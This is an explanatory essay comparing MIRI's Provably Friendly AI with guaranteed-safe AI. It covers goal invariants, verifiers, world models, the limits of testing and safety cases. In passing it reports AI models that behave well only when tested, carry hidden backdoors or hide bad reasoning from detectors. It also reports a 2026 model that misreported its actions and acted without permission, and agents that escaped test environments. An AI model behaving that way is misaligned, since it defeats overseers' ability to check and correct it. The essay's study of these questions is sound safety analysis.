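# Guaranteed-Safe AI Compared with the Ideal of a Provably Friendly AI

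## What did each programme set out to prove?

Provably Friendly AI and guaranteed-safe AI are two proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safe by mathematical proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, worked on the older one from about 2001 to 2015 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit he helped found. He and his colleagues there hoped for an AI that would aim at what is good for people and keep that aim however often it rewrote its own program, and they looked for mathematics that could support that hope. The newer proposal dates from 2023 and comes from a largely different group, including the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of research in Britain.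 *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named it. In this scheme, a separate procedure checks the AI's outputs, or its whole way of choosing them, against a written safety standard, using a mathematical description of the world in which the AI acts. The scheme therefore does not depend on the AI's own aims.

Neither group thinks testing alone is enough, since a system more capable than its testers may do things that no test covered. They differ over what to prove. Yudkowsky and MIRI wanted a proof about a mind and all its successors, while the Guaranteed-Safe AI group wants one about a system's decisions, measured against a specification that people have written and can argue over.

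### The older programme: goals that survive rewriting

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them. The definition applied to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, with no upper limit on their capability. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design and add computing power might surpass the human level very quickly, and he drew two rules from this. The first was that no solution could rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution might work for a while but would then fail completely. The second was that a cautious designer should assume that nobody can constrain such an AI by force.

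With fences ruled out, the designer can work only on the AI's own goals. A short introduction from the same year, *What is Friendly AI?*, contrasts Friendly AI with the endless safeguards of popular fiction: "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." The book therefore dealt with the design of goal systems rather than the content of the goals, according to the entry *Creating Friendly AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue what people intend.

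The book also describes a perfect Friendly AI, which creates no risk at all and does the right thing even where all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Yudkowsky presented this ideal as an exercise for the start of a design, before anyone knows which trade-offs are unavoidable, and not as a promise. One of his examples does apply to the real programme. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller sends cars to whichever side of the road produces fewer accidents. The Friendly act therefore depends on the facts, so the designers cannot write out in advance what the AI should do in every situation.

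MIRI's writers liked to use Gandhi to explain why an AI that can change its goals would keep them. Offered a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people, Gandhi will refuse it, because he does not now want people killed. An AI that can foresee the results of rewriting itself has the same reason to leave its goals alone. But its foresight may fail, and an AI on its way to great intelligence might make a million successive changes to its code, none of which can be allowed to be catastrophic. If each change independently carried a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. Making each change very likely to be safe is therefore not enough, which is why MIRI sought proof.

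In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that a Friendly AI must maintain "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". An invariant is a property that stays the same while other things change. Yudkowsky needed a proof by induction. Write A₀ for the first AI, Aₙ₊₁ for the version that Aₙ writes to replace itself, and I for the property that has to last. The designers must show that A₀ has I, and that any version with I will write only a successor that also has I. Every later version then has the property, even if the designers can't follow its thinking. An agent that keeps its goals and its way of deciding when it is free to rewrite both is usually called reflectively stable.

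A proof of this kind would show that the goal lasts, but Yudkowsky stressed that it would not show that the goal is good. He listed three tasks for Friendly AI: keeping the invariant through self-modification, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework for the invariant "that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He called the first relatively straightforward in theory and considered the framework the hard part. An AI whose invariant is the pressing of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces, even though both had kept their goals perfectly. The same essay's list of ways to exterminate humanity included achieving deductive self-improvement, at a probability of nearly 100 per cent, without understanding which invariant one had chosen. His own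 candidate for the content was coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky described the task as choosing a sufficiently powerful optimization process, one that steers events toward a target, and giving it an appropriate target. He held up as a model the engineer who uses rigorous theory to select a design and then builds it.

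MIRI's technical agenda turned this attitude into a list of research problems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct the mistakes they are bound to make. Most of the problems on which they could see a way to start belonged to reliability. They warned against a system that merely seems to work, and told a story to show why. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported on a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by variation and selection, whose task was to produce an oscillator. It used the tracks of a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that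 seemed relevant would never have yielded that solution. (A proof about the simplified circuit would have missed the radio as well, which is a difficulty for the newer programme.)

Soares and Fallenstein asked for "formal understanding", which meant knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and exactly why this practical system should be expected to solve it. The second part had to wait until somebody had a practical design. They used chess as an analogy for the first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, so Shannon's description is not a chess program, but programmers can use it to understand what their practical shortcuts are approximating. MIRI wanted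 a similar description of general intelligence, which would be much less than a proof that a working machine was safe.

Strict proof entered the discussion with self-improvement. Soares and Fallenstein argued that if an AI becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on whether the original AI reasoned correctly about its own modifications. It cannot do this by working out what its successor would do in each situation, because then the successor would be no cleverer than it is. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, which they called Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. They wrote that existing techniques could verify that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that an artificial general running an entire war would be harder to verify, because it would have far more freedom and would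 think of things its makers did not. They thought the AI might need something like a formal proof for decisions as important as a rewrite, even if it reasoned less strictly elsewhere. Such proofs run into the Löbian obstacle, a limit in logic on how far a system can trust another that reasons as it does.

Soares and Fallenstein did not set out to prove that an AI would have good effects or that its goal would be the right one. Even a highly reliable design that tolerates its makers' errors does not guarantee a good effect, because the effect still depends on the goal. They thought it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out the operators' intentions in full for a machine, so the AI would have to learn what people value from examples and questions. They offered no theorem to show that it would learn correctly. They also left aside program verification, which they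 called "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, because an active community was already working on it. Nine years later, the guaranteed-safe programme started from that community's methods.

The 2014 agenda already shows some retreat from proof compared with Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. The essay treats deductive self-improvement as something theory should be able to deliver. The agenda starts from formal logic, reports partial solutions in toy models, and assumes that practical agents will reason about their successors under uncertainty. MIRI later moved away from the research. In a January 2024 strategy statement, it put policy and public communication first because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. That judgement about timing leaves open whether the proof was possible in principle.

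### The newer programme: actions that pass a check

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) look for a safeguard that people could rely on even if artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to match the best people in every field, were hostile or served a hostile user. They propose relying on mathematics, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore require an AI whose workings nobody understands to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. Whether the proof is valid does not depend on the AI's motives.

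In 2001, Yudkowsky told designers to assume that force would fail against a superior mind and to work on what it wants. Tegmark and Omohundro reverse this assumption and rely on constraint, provided that the constraint is a theorem and that physical machines enforce it.

They rely on formal verification. An engineer describes a program or circuit as a mathematical object, writes its requirements in a formal language, and proves by machine-checkable logic that the object meets them. Verifying a sorting program covers every possible list, not just the ones used in testing. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), as real software that people have formally verified, though only "with gargantuan effort". They expect AI to do such work quickly and at scale. Some useful requirements are also short, for instance that nobody can access a computer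 without valid credentials.

A finished verification can produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small, simple program can check step by step, so nobody has to trust whoever found it. The checking is mechanical even if finding the proof took great ingenuity. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a checker with a few hundred lines of human-written code, and conclude that people need to understand only those lines, not the proof or the system it is about.

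In the 1990s George Necula had put such certificates to practical use in proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof of its own good behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to machines that act in the physical world. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make the DNA and spread the virus by drone. If all the equipment were provably safe, the plan would be checked at every stage. The design program would release only designs with a safety proof, the DNA synthesiser would not run without one, and the drone would not take off. People would write the requirements themselves, with AI helping them find gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro also allow for rules about rules, and suggest that at the highest level these might encode basic human values. This would partly revive the older ambition of a provably friendly AI, but they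 do not need it for nearer and easier targets.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with seventeen authors, grouped this proposal with several related ones. According to its acknowledgements, it was at the Bletchley summit, the British government's November 2023 meeting on AI safety, that Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple recognised how similar their agendas were. Dalrymple's agenda, Safeguarded AI, is the one that ARIA funds. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components.

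The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. It has to cover every future effect that matters for safety, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It should express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier is the procedure that proves, or at least bounds, how far the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Harm comes from the consequences of an output, and a proof can cover those only if the world model describes them. Without a world model, the verifier could check only how outputs relate to inputs, for example that the program never prints a certain string.

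One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Most orders serve medicine or research, but a few could help someone build a pathogen. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins and to accept those that serve human health. Without the second requirement, the system could satisfy any limit on harm by rejecting every order. For each sequence, the system must establish that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

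In an appendix Dalrymple and colleagues write the whole arrangement as a tuple, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩.

- The policy π takes the history of what the AI has observed and done, and returns a probability for each possible next action. In the example it reads an order and settles whether to make the sequence or refuse it.
- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes.
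- The specification ψ assigns to each policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. For the screener this could be the highest probability, over the whole set, that some accepted order leads to a pathogen within a year.
- The verifier V computes or estimates that number and returns a set of values in which it lies, such as an interval.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result, V(π, m), lies within a set of permissible values fixed beforehand. The verifier may also run on indefinitely and improve its estimate as it goes, in which case its intervals ought to shrink. (The appendix prints the condition the other way round, presumably by a slip.)

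In an invented example, the permissible values run from 0 to 0.001, or one chance in a thousand per year, and the screener accepts 10,000 orders a year from a disputed family of sequences. Some virologists hold that each order has at most one chance in a hundred million of ending in a pathogen, others say one in a million, and nobody can put a sensible probability on either camp being right. This is Knightian uncertainty, and it is why m returns a set of distributions rather than a single one. Over the year, the risk adds up to at most 0.0001 on the first view and at most 0.01 on the second. The verifier has to allow for both, so it can certify nothing better than the interval from 0 to 0.01, and the screener fails. If its makers change π so that it refuses the disputed family, and the risk from the remaining orders adds up to no more than 0.0001, it passes. The original screener failed even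 though nobody had shown it was dangerous, because the burden of proof lies on the developer, who could not meet it.

The calculation uses no information about how the screener works internally. The screener could be a neural network that no one can interpret, and Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that their approach is neutral about how the AI is produced. They require less here than Tegmark and Omohundro, who doubted that anyone could verify language models directly and expected most of the powerful code in their scheme to be ordinary software that neural networks had helped to discover. The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues also differs sharply from the older programme, which was entirely about the AI's internal workings.

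### What the proofs leave to trust

Every such guarantee has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. For the DNA screener, the base includes the checker's few hundred lines of code, the processor that runs them, the biology in the world model, the definition of a harmful sequence, and the figure of one in a thousand. It also includes the connection to the synthesiser, which must make exactly the sequence the screener approved. An error in any of these can leave the public unprotected even if the proof is valid.

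Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Their remedy, taken from Tegmark and Omohundro, is to extend verification to processors, memory and sensors, with a protocol that reveals tampering. Verifying a layer removes it from the trusted base, which is everything that must be assumed correct without proof. Some of that base always remains, because the bottom layer rests on physics and a theorem cannot show that the requirement it proves is the right one.

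The older programme also had a trusted base, though MIRI did not describe its problem in those terms. It contained the designers' choice of a goal, or of a method for the AI to learn one, and the first AI's judgement about its successors. This base has fewer items than the screener's, but they are harder to inspect. A regulator can read a specification and dispute the figure in it, and Dalrymple and colleagues count this kind of outside scrutiny among the main benefits of their approach. It is much less clear what a regulator would read to dispute the goals of an AI that has rewritten itself many times.

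### How the newer authors treat the older work

Dalrymple and colleagues seldom mention Friendly AI. They cite *Creating Friendly AI* once, in a list of warnings about advanced AI that runs from Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing to the present. The passage presents the book as a statement of the danger, not as an early attempt at a solution. They also cite a 2015 MIRI paper on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to accept correction, as an example of a condition that makes a system safer without ensuring safety.

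The paper ranks approaches on three charts, for world models, specifications and verifiers. MIRI's agenda, under its title "Agent Foundations", appears only on the chart for world models, and it is not among the paper's central examples of guaranteed-safe AI. The placing is a little odd, because the two groups use "world model" for different things. For Soares and Fallenstein, the problem of realistic world models was how an agent that is part of the world can learn about that world and find its goals in it. In guaranteed-safe AI, people use the model to check the agent, which may have another model or none. The newer scheme does include the ambition of specifying human values in full, as Level 7, the top of its scale for specifications, where the specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Dalrymple and colleagues do not make this a prerequisite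 for their programme, and they list hand-written rules for limited properties at Level 3.

Personal links between the programmes are closer than the citations suggest. Omohundro, who co-wrote both newer papers, argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources, and MIRI's 2014 agenda uses that argument as a premise. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, wrote a blurb for *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2024 Dalrymple thanked him for the "open agency model", which separates the jobs of specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution. Guaranteed-safe AI keeps this separation, which a single Friendly mind would not have needed.

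The division also affects when the proving happens. MIRI's AI would have had to be correct before it first rewrote itself, and would then have had to do the proving itself for each successor. Dalrymple and colleagues allow verification before deployment or while the system runs. They also suggest deploying an AI for a fixed term, after which it would shut down or go into a safe mode unless it passed verification again. With a short term, the verifier has to reason about a shorter period.

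| | Provably Friendly AI | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | An AI and every successor it writes | An AI's policy, or a single output |
| Property proved | The goal stays the same through each rewriting | Effects stay within a written specification, relative to a world model |
| Whom one has to trust | The designers who chose the goal or the way of learning it; the first AI as judge of its successors | The authors and auditors of the world model and specification; the makers of the checker and the hardware |
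| Time of the proof | Before the first rewrite, then at every rewrite, by the AI itself | Before deployment, while the system runs, or again at the end of a fixed term |

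## Why ask for proof instead of learning from failures?

Most technologies became safe through repeated failures. Engineers built something, saw it break, worked out why and built the next one differently. Advocates of Friendly AI and of guaranteed-safe AI both hold that people cannot rely on this method for very powerful AI. Their reasons partly differ, and either set needs a further argument to justify asking for mathematical proof.

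### Getting it right the first time

The older reason comes from Yudkowsky. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Some failures of a very capable AI would be permanent, because they would leave nobody able to correct them.
2. An AI that behaves well while it is too weak to cause such a failure may not behave well once it is strong enough.
3. The design therefore has to be right before anyone runs it at the dangerous level.

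Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk already contains every step of this argument. He wrote that during development, an AI's programmers are cleverer than it is and can change its code whether or not it agrees. Once it is cleverer than they are, it may resist correction if its goals turn out to be wrong, and it would probably win. To explain why good behaviour during development proves little, he retold a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted its training photographs and a further set that the researchers had held back, but it did no better than chance in the army's own trials. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-back photographs could not reveal this because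 they had the same flaw.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky used "first critical try" to mean the first time anyone runs an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it had the wrong aims. An AI able to break into enough computers to build something cleverer than itself would be that intelligent. He agreed that people can learn many things beforehand from weaker systems, but if the first critical try went wrong, no one would be left to learn from the mistake.

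Yudkowsky gave several reasons why good behaviour might not carry over. Developers cannot train an AI out of lethal behaviour by letting it kill people and marking the result as wrong, so whatever they teach it in safe conditions has to hold in dangerous ones. Greater ability also brings new options. A weak AI never has a real chance to overpower its makers, so its conduct is little evidence of what it would do with one. An AI that understands its situation might also behave well in order to pass its tests. Yudkowsky guessed, without measurements, that this kind of deception arises about midway through the sequence of such problems, so around half of them would appear later still.

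Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is a single case, human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and for tens of thousands of years human behaviour served that end well enough. Then technology, including contraception, advanced very fast, and it stopped doing so. Yudkowsky expected the reply that training shapes a neural network more directly than evolution shapes a brain. He thought people who said this gave too little weight to the only recorded case of such a process producing general intelligence.

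Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One comparison they use is a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch.

### From foresight to proof

These steps show only that the builders need good reason beforehand to think a design will work, and people have good reason to believe many things they have never proved. Yudkowsky accepts this. In *AGI Ruin* he says he is not asking for "provable" alignment or for certainty, and would take a powerful AI that did some decisive piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. He also imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work robustly, and thinks that with it people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The knowledge in that book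 would have come from a century of retries, and it need not include any theorems about safety.

The case for proof depends on a further premise, that nothing less would give enough confidence. MIRI's writers once claimed this, though they did not think a proof would guarantee success. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) to correct the impression that MIRI was promising certainty. People might formalise friendliness wrongly or make a mistake in the reasoning, so a proof could only make success more likely. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" for that reason. They also did not expect to verify a whole AI, and thought a proof might cover only its top layer of control. Yet Muehlhauser also asserted the missing premise, writing, "If we don't prove it correct, it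 definitely won't work." He did little to support it. He said that formal proofs give more precision than any other method, which may well be true, but it does not follow that every less precise method must fail.

Yudkowsky gave a better reason in a 2005 mailing list comment, which Muehlhauser quotes. He accepted that a proof doesn't give certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Ordinary judgement can fail at every step, and the small chances of error add up. The argument is serious when an AI rewrites itself repeatedly, but much weaker when people retrain the AI a few times a year and inspect it in between.

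It also assumes that the proof is sound. Gwern argues in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that published proofs are wrong often enough to limit how far anyone should trust one. Muehlhauser gives an example from cryptography. Boldyreva and colleagues proposed a digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page proof of its security, and two years later another team showed how to break it easily. A mechanical checker would catch most errors of this kind.

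Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find the remaining weaknesses and exploit them. An engineer who guards only against chance failures can tolerate a fault that appears once in a billion uses, but an intelligent enemy will look for that fault. This is a good argument about security, although a system may have no exploitable weakness even if nobody has proved it. The defenders would then lack grounds for confidence, and Tegmark and Omohundro do distinguish a world that merely turns out safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is.

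Not everyone in the newer group has put it so strongly. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, which Omohundro posted on his site Self-Aware Systems in 2013, calls proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* calls it a "critical but underexplored foundation" for verifying AI. Omohundro's 2023 paper with Tegmark made a stronger claim in its subtitle, "The Only Path to Controllable AGI".

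Yudkowsky, by contrast, still argued that AI had to be right the first time but stopped expecting proof to make that possible in time. In a 2008 post, he wrote that the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI was for programmers with deep insight into intelligence to build a mind that could make provably correct, or provably noncatastrophic, changes to itself. By 2022, he was writing that, with current methods, nobody had any general idea how to put a particular inner property into an AI or verify that it was there. The older programme had depended on proofs about such properties.

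### What tests cannot establish

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* starts its argument from the limits of testing, and most of that argument would apply even to machines that could never threaten humanity. Developers have independent testers and red teams (people who play the attacker) try to make a new model misbehave. If the testers find a fault, the developers can fix it or stop, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the testers find none, the developers still have no figure for how safe the model is. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone might also have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and cryptography can make a backdoor very hard to find without the trigger. Once the model is in use, people will try to break it, and they may be better at it than the testers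 were. The model may also detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present. Conditions will change after testing too, partly because of powerful AI itself.

One of their examples is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. They say its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. This overstates the evidence, because a car that fails on average once in a million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of covering a million without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Other drivers may also get used to these cars and drive more aggressively around them, which would undermine the figure.

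The same arithmetic connects this argument to Yudkowsky's. Developers would need about 3,000 trials without a catastrophe to establish by trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that an AI has less than one chance in a thousand of causing a permanent catastrophe each time they set it a certain task. Every trial would carry the risk they were trying to measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept tests as evidence. Developers can strengthen that evidence by searching for the worst inputs or by running simulations with randomly varied conditions. They can also reason about how parts fail together. If two detectors each miss one dangerous input in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. The failures are no longer independent if an attacker finds an input that fools both. A good theory of how neural networks generalise might one day justify extending test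 results to new situations. The paper requires a "positive safety case", an argument that gives quantifiable guarantees on empirical grounds, theoretical grounds or both.

They expect tests to fall short for systems at Level 3 or above on a scale of danger devised by the AI company Anthropic, and they think an assurance of safety for these systems will need an explicit model of the world. Level 3 covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy.

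Yudkowsky also worries that an AI may recognise a test and that conditions may change after it. Backdoors, missed faults and hostile users are familiar problems from computer security, and they would matter even if people could recover from every failure. The newer argument depends less on permanent catastrophe than Yudkowsky's does. Under the newer scheme, society would decide how often per year it will accept accidents of each size, up to human extinction. This argument can persuade someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, which helps when the audience includes regulators of aircraft and medical devices.

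### What the bridges teach

Dalrymple and colleagues support the case for theory with bridge failure rates. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers understood the theory more deeply, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4 per cent a decade.

These figures are good evidence that theory can achieve what trial and error without it does not. But they give little reason to think theory can come first, because engineers learned much of it from bridges that fell down. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of the wind but not for the way wind could twist such a light, narrow deck. Their methods had worked on heavier and stiffer bridges, but nobody had tried them on one this light and flexible. After the collapse, engineers began testing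 models of bridges in wind tunnels. If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, the builders of a dangerous AI will not get the chance to learn from a failure in this way.

Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times in *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that aviation also learned through accidents. He urged AI developers not to wait for a catastrophe before building their safety system. His advice makes sense if small accidents can teach people how to prevent a large one.

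Researchers occasionally understand a danger before it happens. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* gives the example of covert channels, which are ways to secretly send information out of a computer through parts that weren't designed for communication. Security researchers studied them successfully decades before anyone saw one in real use. MIRI added that nobody knew whether early work on AGI would go as well.

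### Learning in small steps

Critics of the single-try argument usually doubt that a sharp line separates safe systems from dangerous ones. If each AI is only a little more capable than the last, its failures should be only a little worse than those people have already survived, and developers will learn lessons from each model that they can apply to the next. OpenAI took this view in a 2025 statement on its approach to safety, which described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, disputed the company's assumptions about how AI would progress. He agreed that AI could in theory remain a mere tool, but thought competition made this almost impossible in practice.

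The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out a policy that suits the gradual view. A developer promises that if a model acquires a dangerous ability, it will have certain protections in place, and will delay deployment or even development until it does. For example, if a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users must have no easy way to get that help from it. People who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree to such a promise. But somebody has to notice the ability in time, which depends on the kind of test that Dalrymple and colleagues distrust.

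Events in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that covers an entire task, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The tests had missed serious problems, as Yudkowsky would expect, but people found the problems while they could still respond.

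Warning signs have also stopped a release. In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the decision and wrote that the industry could do without one model and learn from the failure. Some dangerous tendencies therefore appear early, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Yudkowsky's list.

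Learning from failures provides less assurance than it seems to, because people learn only from the failures their methods can catch. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warns that a developer who trains a model against a detector of bad thoughts will get partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. Either could explain a fall in the number of detected incidents. A similar doubt applies to the step from small models to large ones. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. That was prudent, but the smaller runs could inform the decision only to the extent that behaviour carries over from one scale to the next, which the single-try argument questions.

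Relying on proof also requires getting something right on the first critical try, because the assumptions in the proof's trusted base, including those about what an attacker can do, first face dangerous conditions when the system becomes dangerous. Muehlhauser describes how Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that decrypting messages in his cipher without the key was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the cipher much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was true, but it did not cover that attack. Cryptographers could broaden their definition of an attack and continue their work.

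The list of assumptions behind a proof gives people something definite to examine. They can safely check some assumptions, such as whether a processor adds correctly, but not an assumption about what a much cleverer adversary will think of. Proof therefore shrinks the untested part of a design, but what remains can be tested only under dangerous conditions.

### Assurance without proof

Other industries already demand assurance in advance without demanding a proof. They use safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The evidence may include a proof, along with test results, records of earlier use and expert judgement. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI will not cause a catastrophe.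 The AI may be wholly unable to cause one, control measures may be strong enough to stop it, or it may be trustworthy despite having the ability. With much more powerful systems, people may instead rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Guaranteed-safe AI is an especially strict safety case, in which the argument must be mathematical and yield a number.

On 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, OpenAI accepted much of the case for assurance in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north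 star". The company doubts that these cases can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexities nobody has seen before. Yudkowsky gives much the same reason for expecting the first critical try to go wrong.

The proposed checks rely heavily on people who are free to disagree. Bu Shuqing reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that a colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case would look for flaws in it and estimate the risk separately, and the training team would have to respond. Any senior reviewer could veto the run. If nobody responded to an urgent alert in time, training would stop automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reported that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the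 company or by the public. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

MIRI wanted proof for self-improvement, but OpenAI has proposed a less definite standard. It said in September that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

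Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he did not think they would be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He wanted any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even one that safeguards prevented or that the model abandoned for strategic reasons. He also worried about an approach that works through a list of known risks.

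An agreement of November 2026 gives a detailed example of such a case. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims about tests and internal use concern what models have done so far, with the abilities they have had so far. The claim about incentives goes further, because it gives a reason to expect that a model would not attempt subversion even when it has an opportunity that no tester gave it. It is also the hardest to check, because the assessors have to infer what the training taught from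 data and behaviour, without a theory that connects the two.

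## Does "guaranteed" mean certain, or only unlikely to cause harm?

In ordinary speech, a guaranteed-safe machine is one that will not hurt anybody. Tegmark and Omohundro came close to this sense in 2023, when they wrote about things a machine provably cannot do. A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues used "guaranteed" more loosely. Their definition accepts a proof that the AI always meets its specification, but also a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, or even an estimate of that limit that approaches the right value as the verifier gets more computing time.

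Loosening "guaranteed" to mean "unlikely to cause harm" is reasonable. Nobody can prove that a newly designed drug will never harm a patient, because the biology is uncertain, but someone might be able to show that the risk is low. Under the looser sense, though, a proof that a DNA synthesiser makes a pathogen in at most one order out of a hundred would be a valid but useless guarantee. The usefulness of a bound depends on how low it is and how the verifier arrived at it.

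### From tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing. At Level 1, people try whatever occurs to them. Level 2 uses a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can audit the results and compare systems. Level 3 fills in test templates at random to cover more cases. Level 4 uses fuzzing, in which a program feeds inputs to the system, monitors the responses and generates new inputs to make it fail. At Level 5, the program also monitors the system's internal states and tries to activate parts that earlier inputs did not. Higher levels are better at finding faults, but when a test finds none, it gives no figure for any faults that remain.

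A Level 6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 7 adds the search techniques of Level 5, so that the verifier first checks the inputs most likely to cause trouble. Both levels come with a theorem, but it describes a limit that no computer reaches. An engineer who stops the verifier after a week cannot tell from the theorem how much of the work was left.

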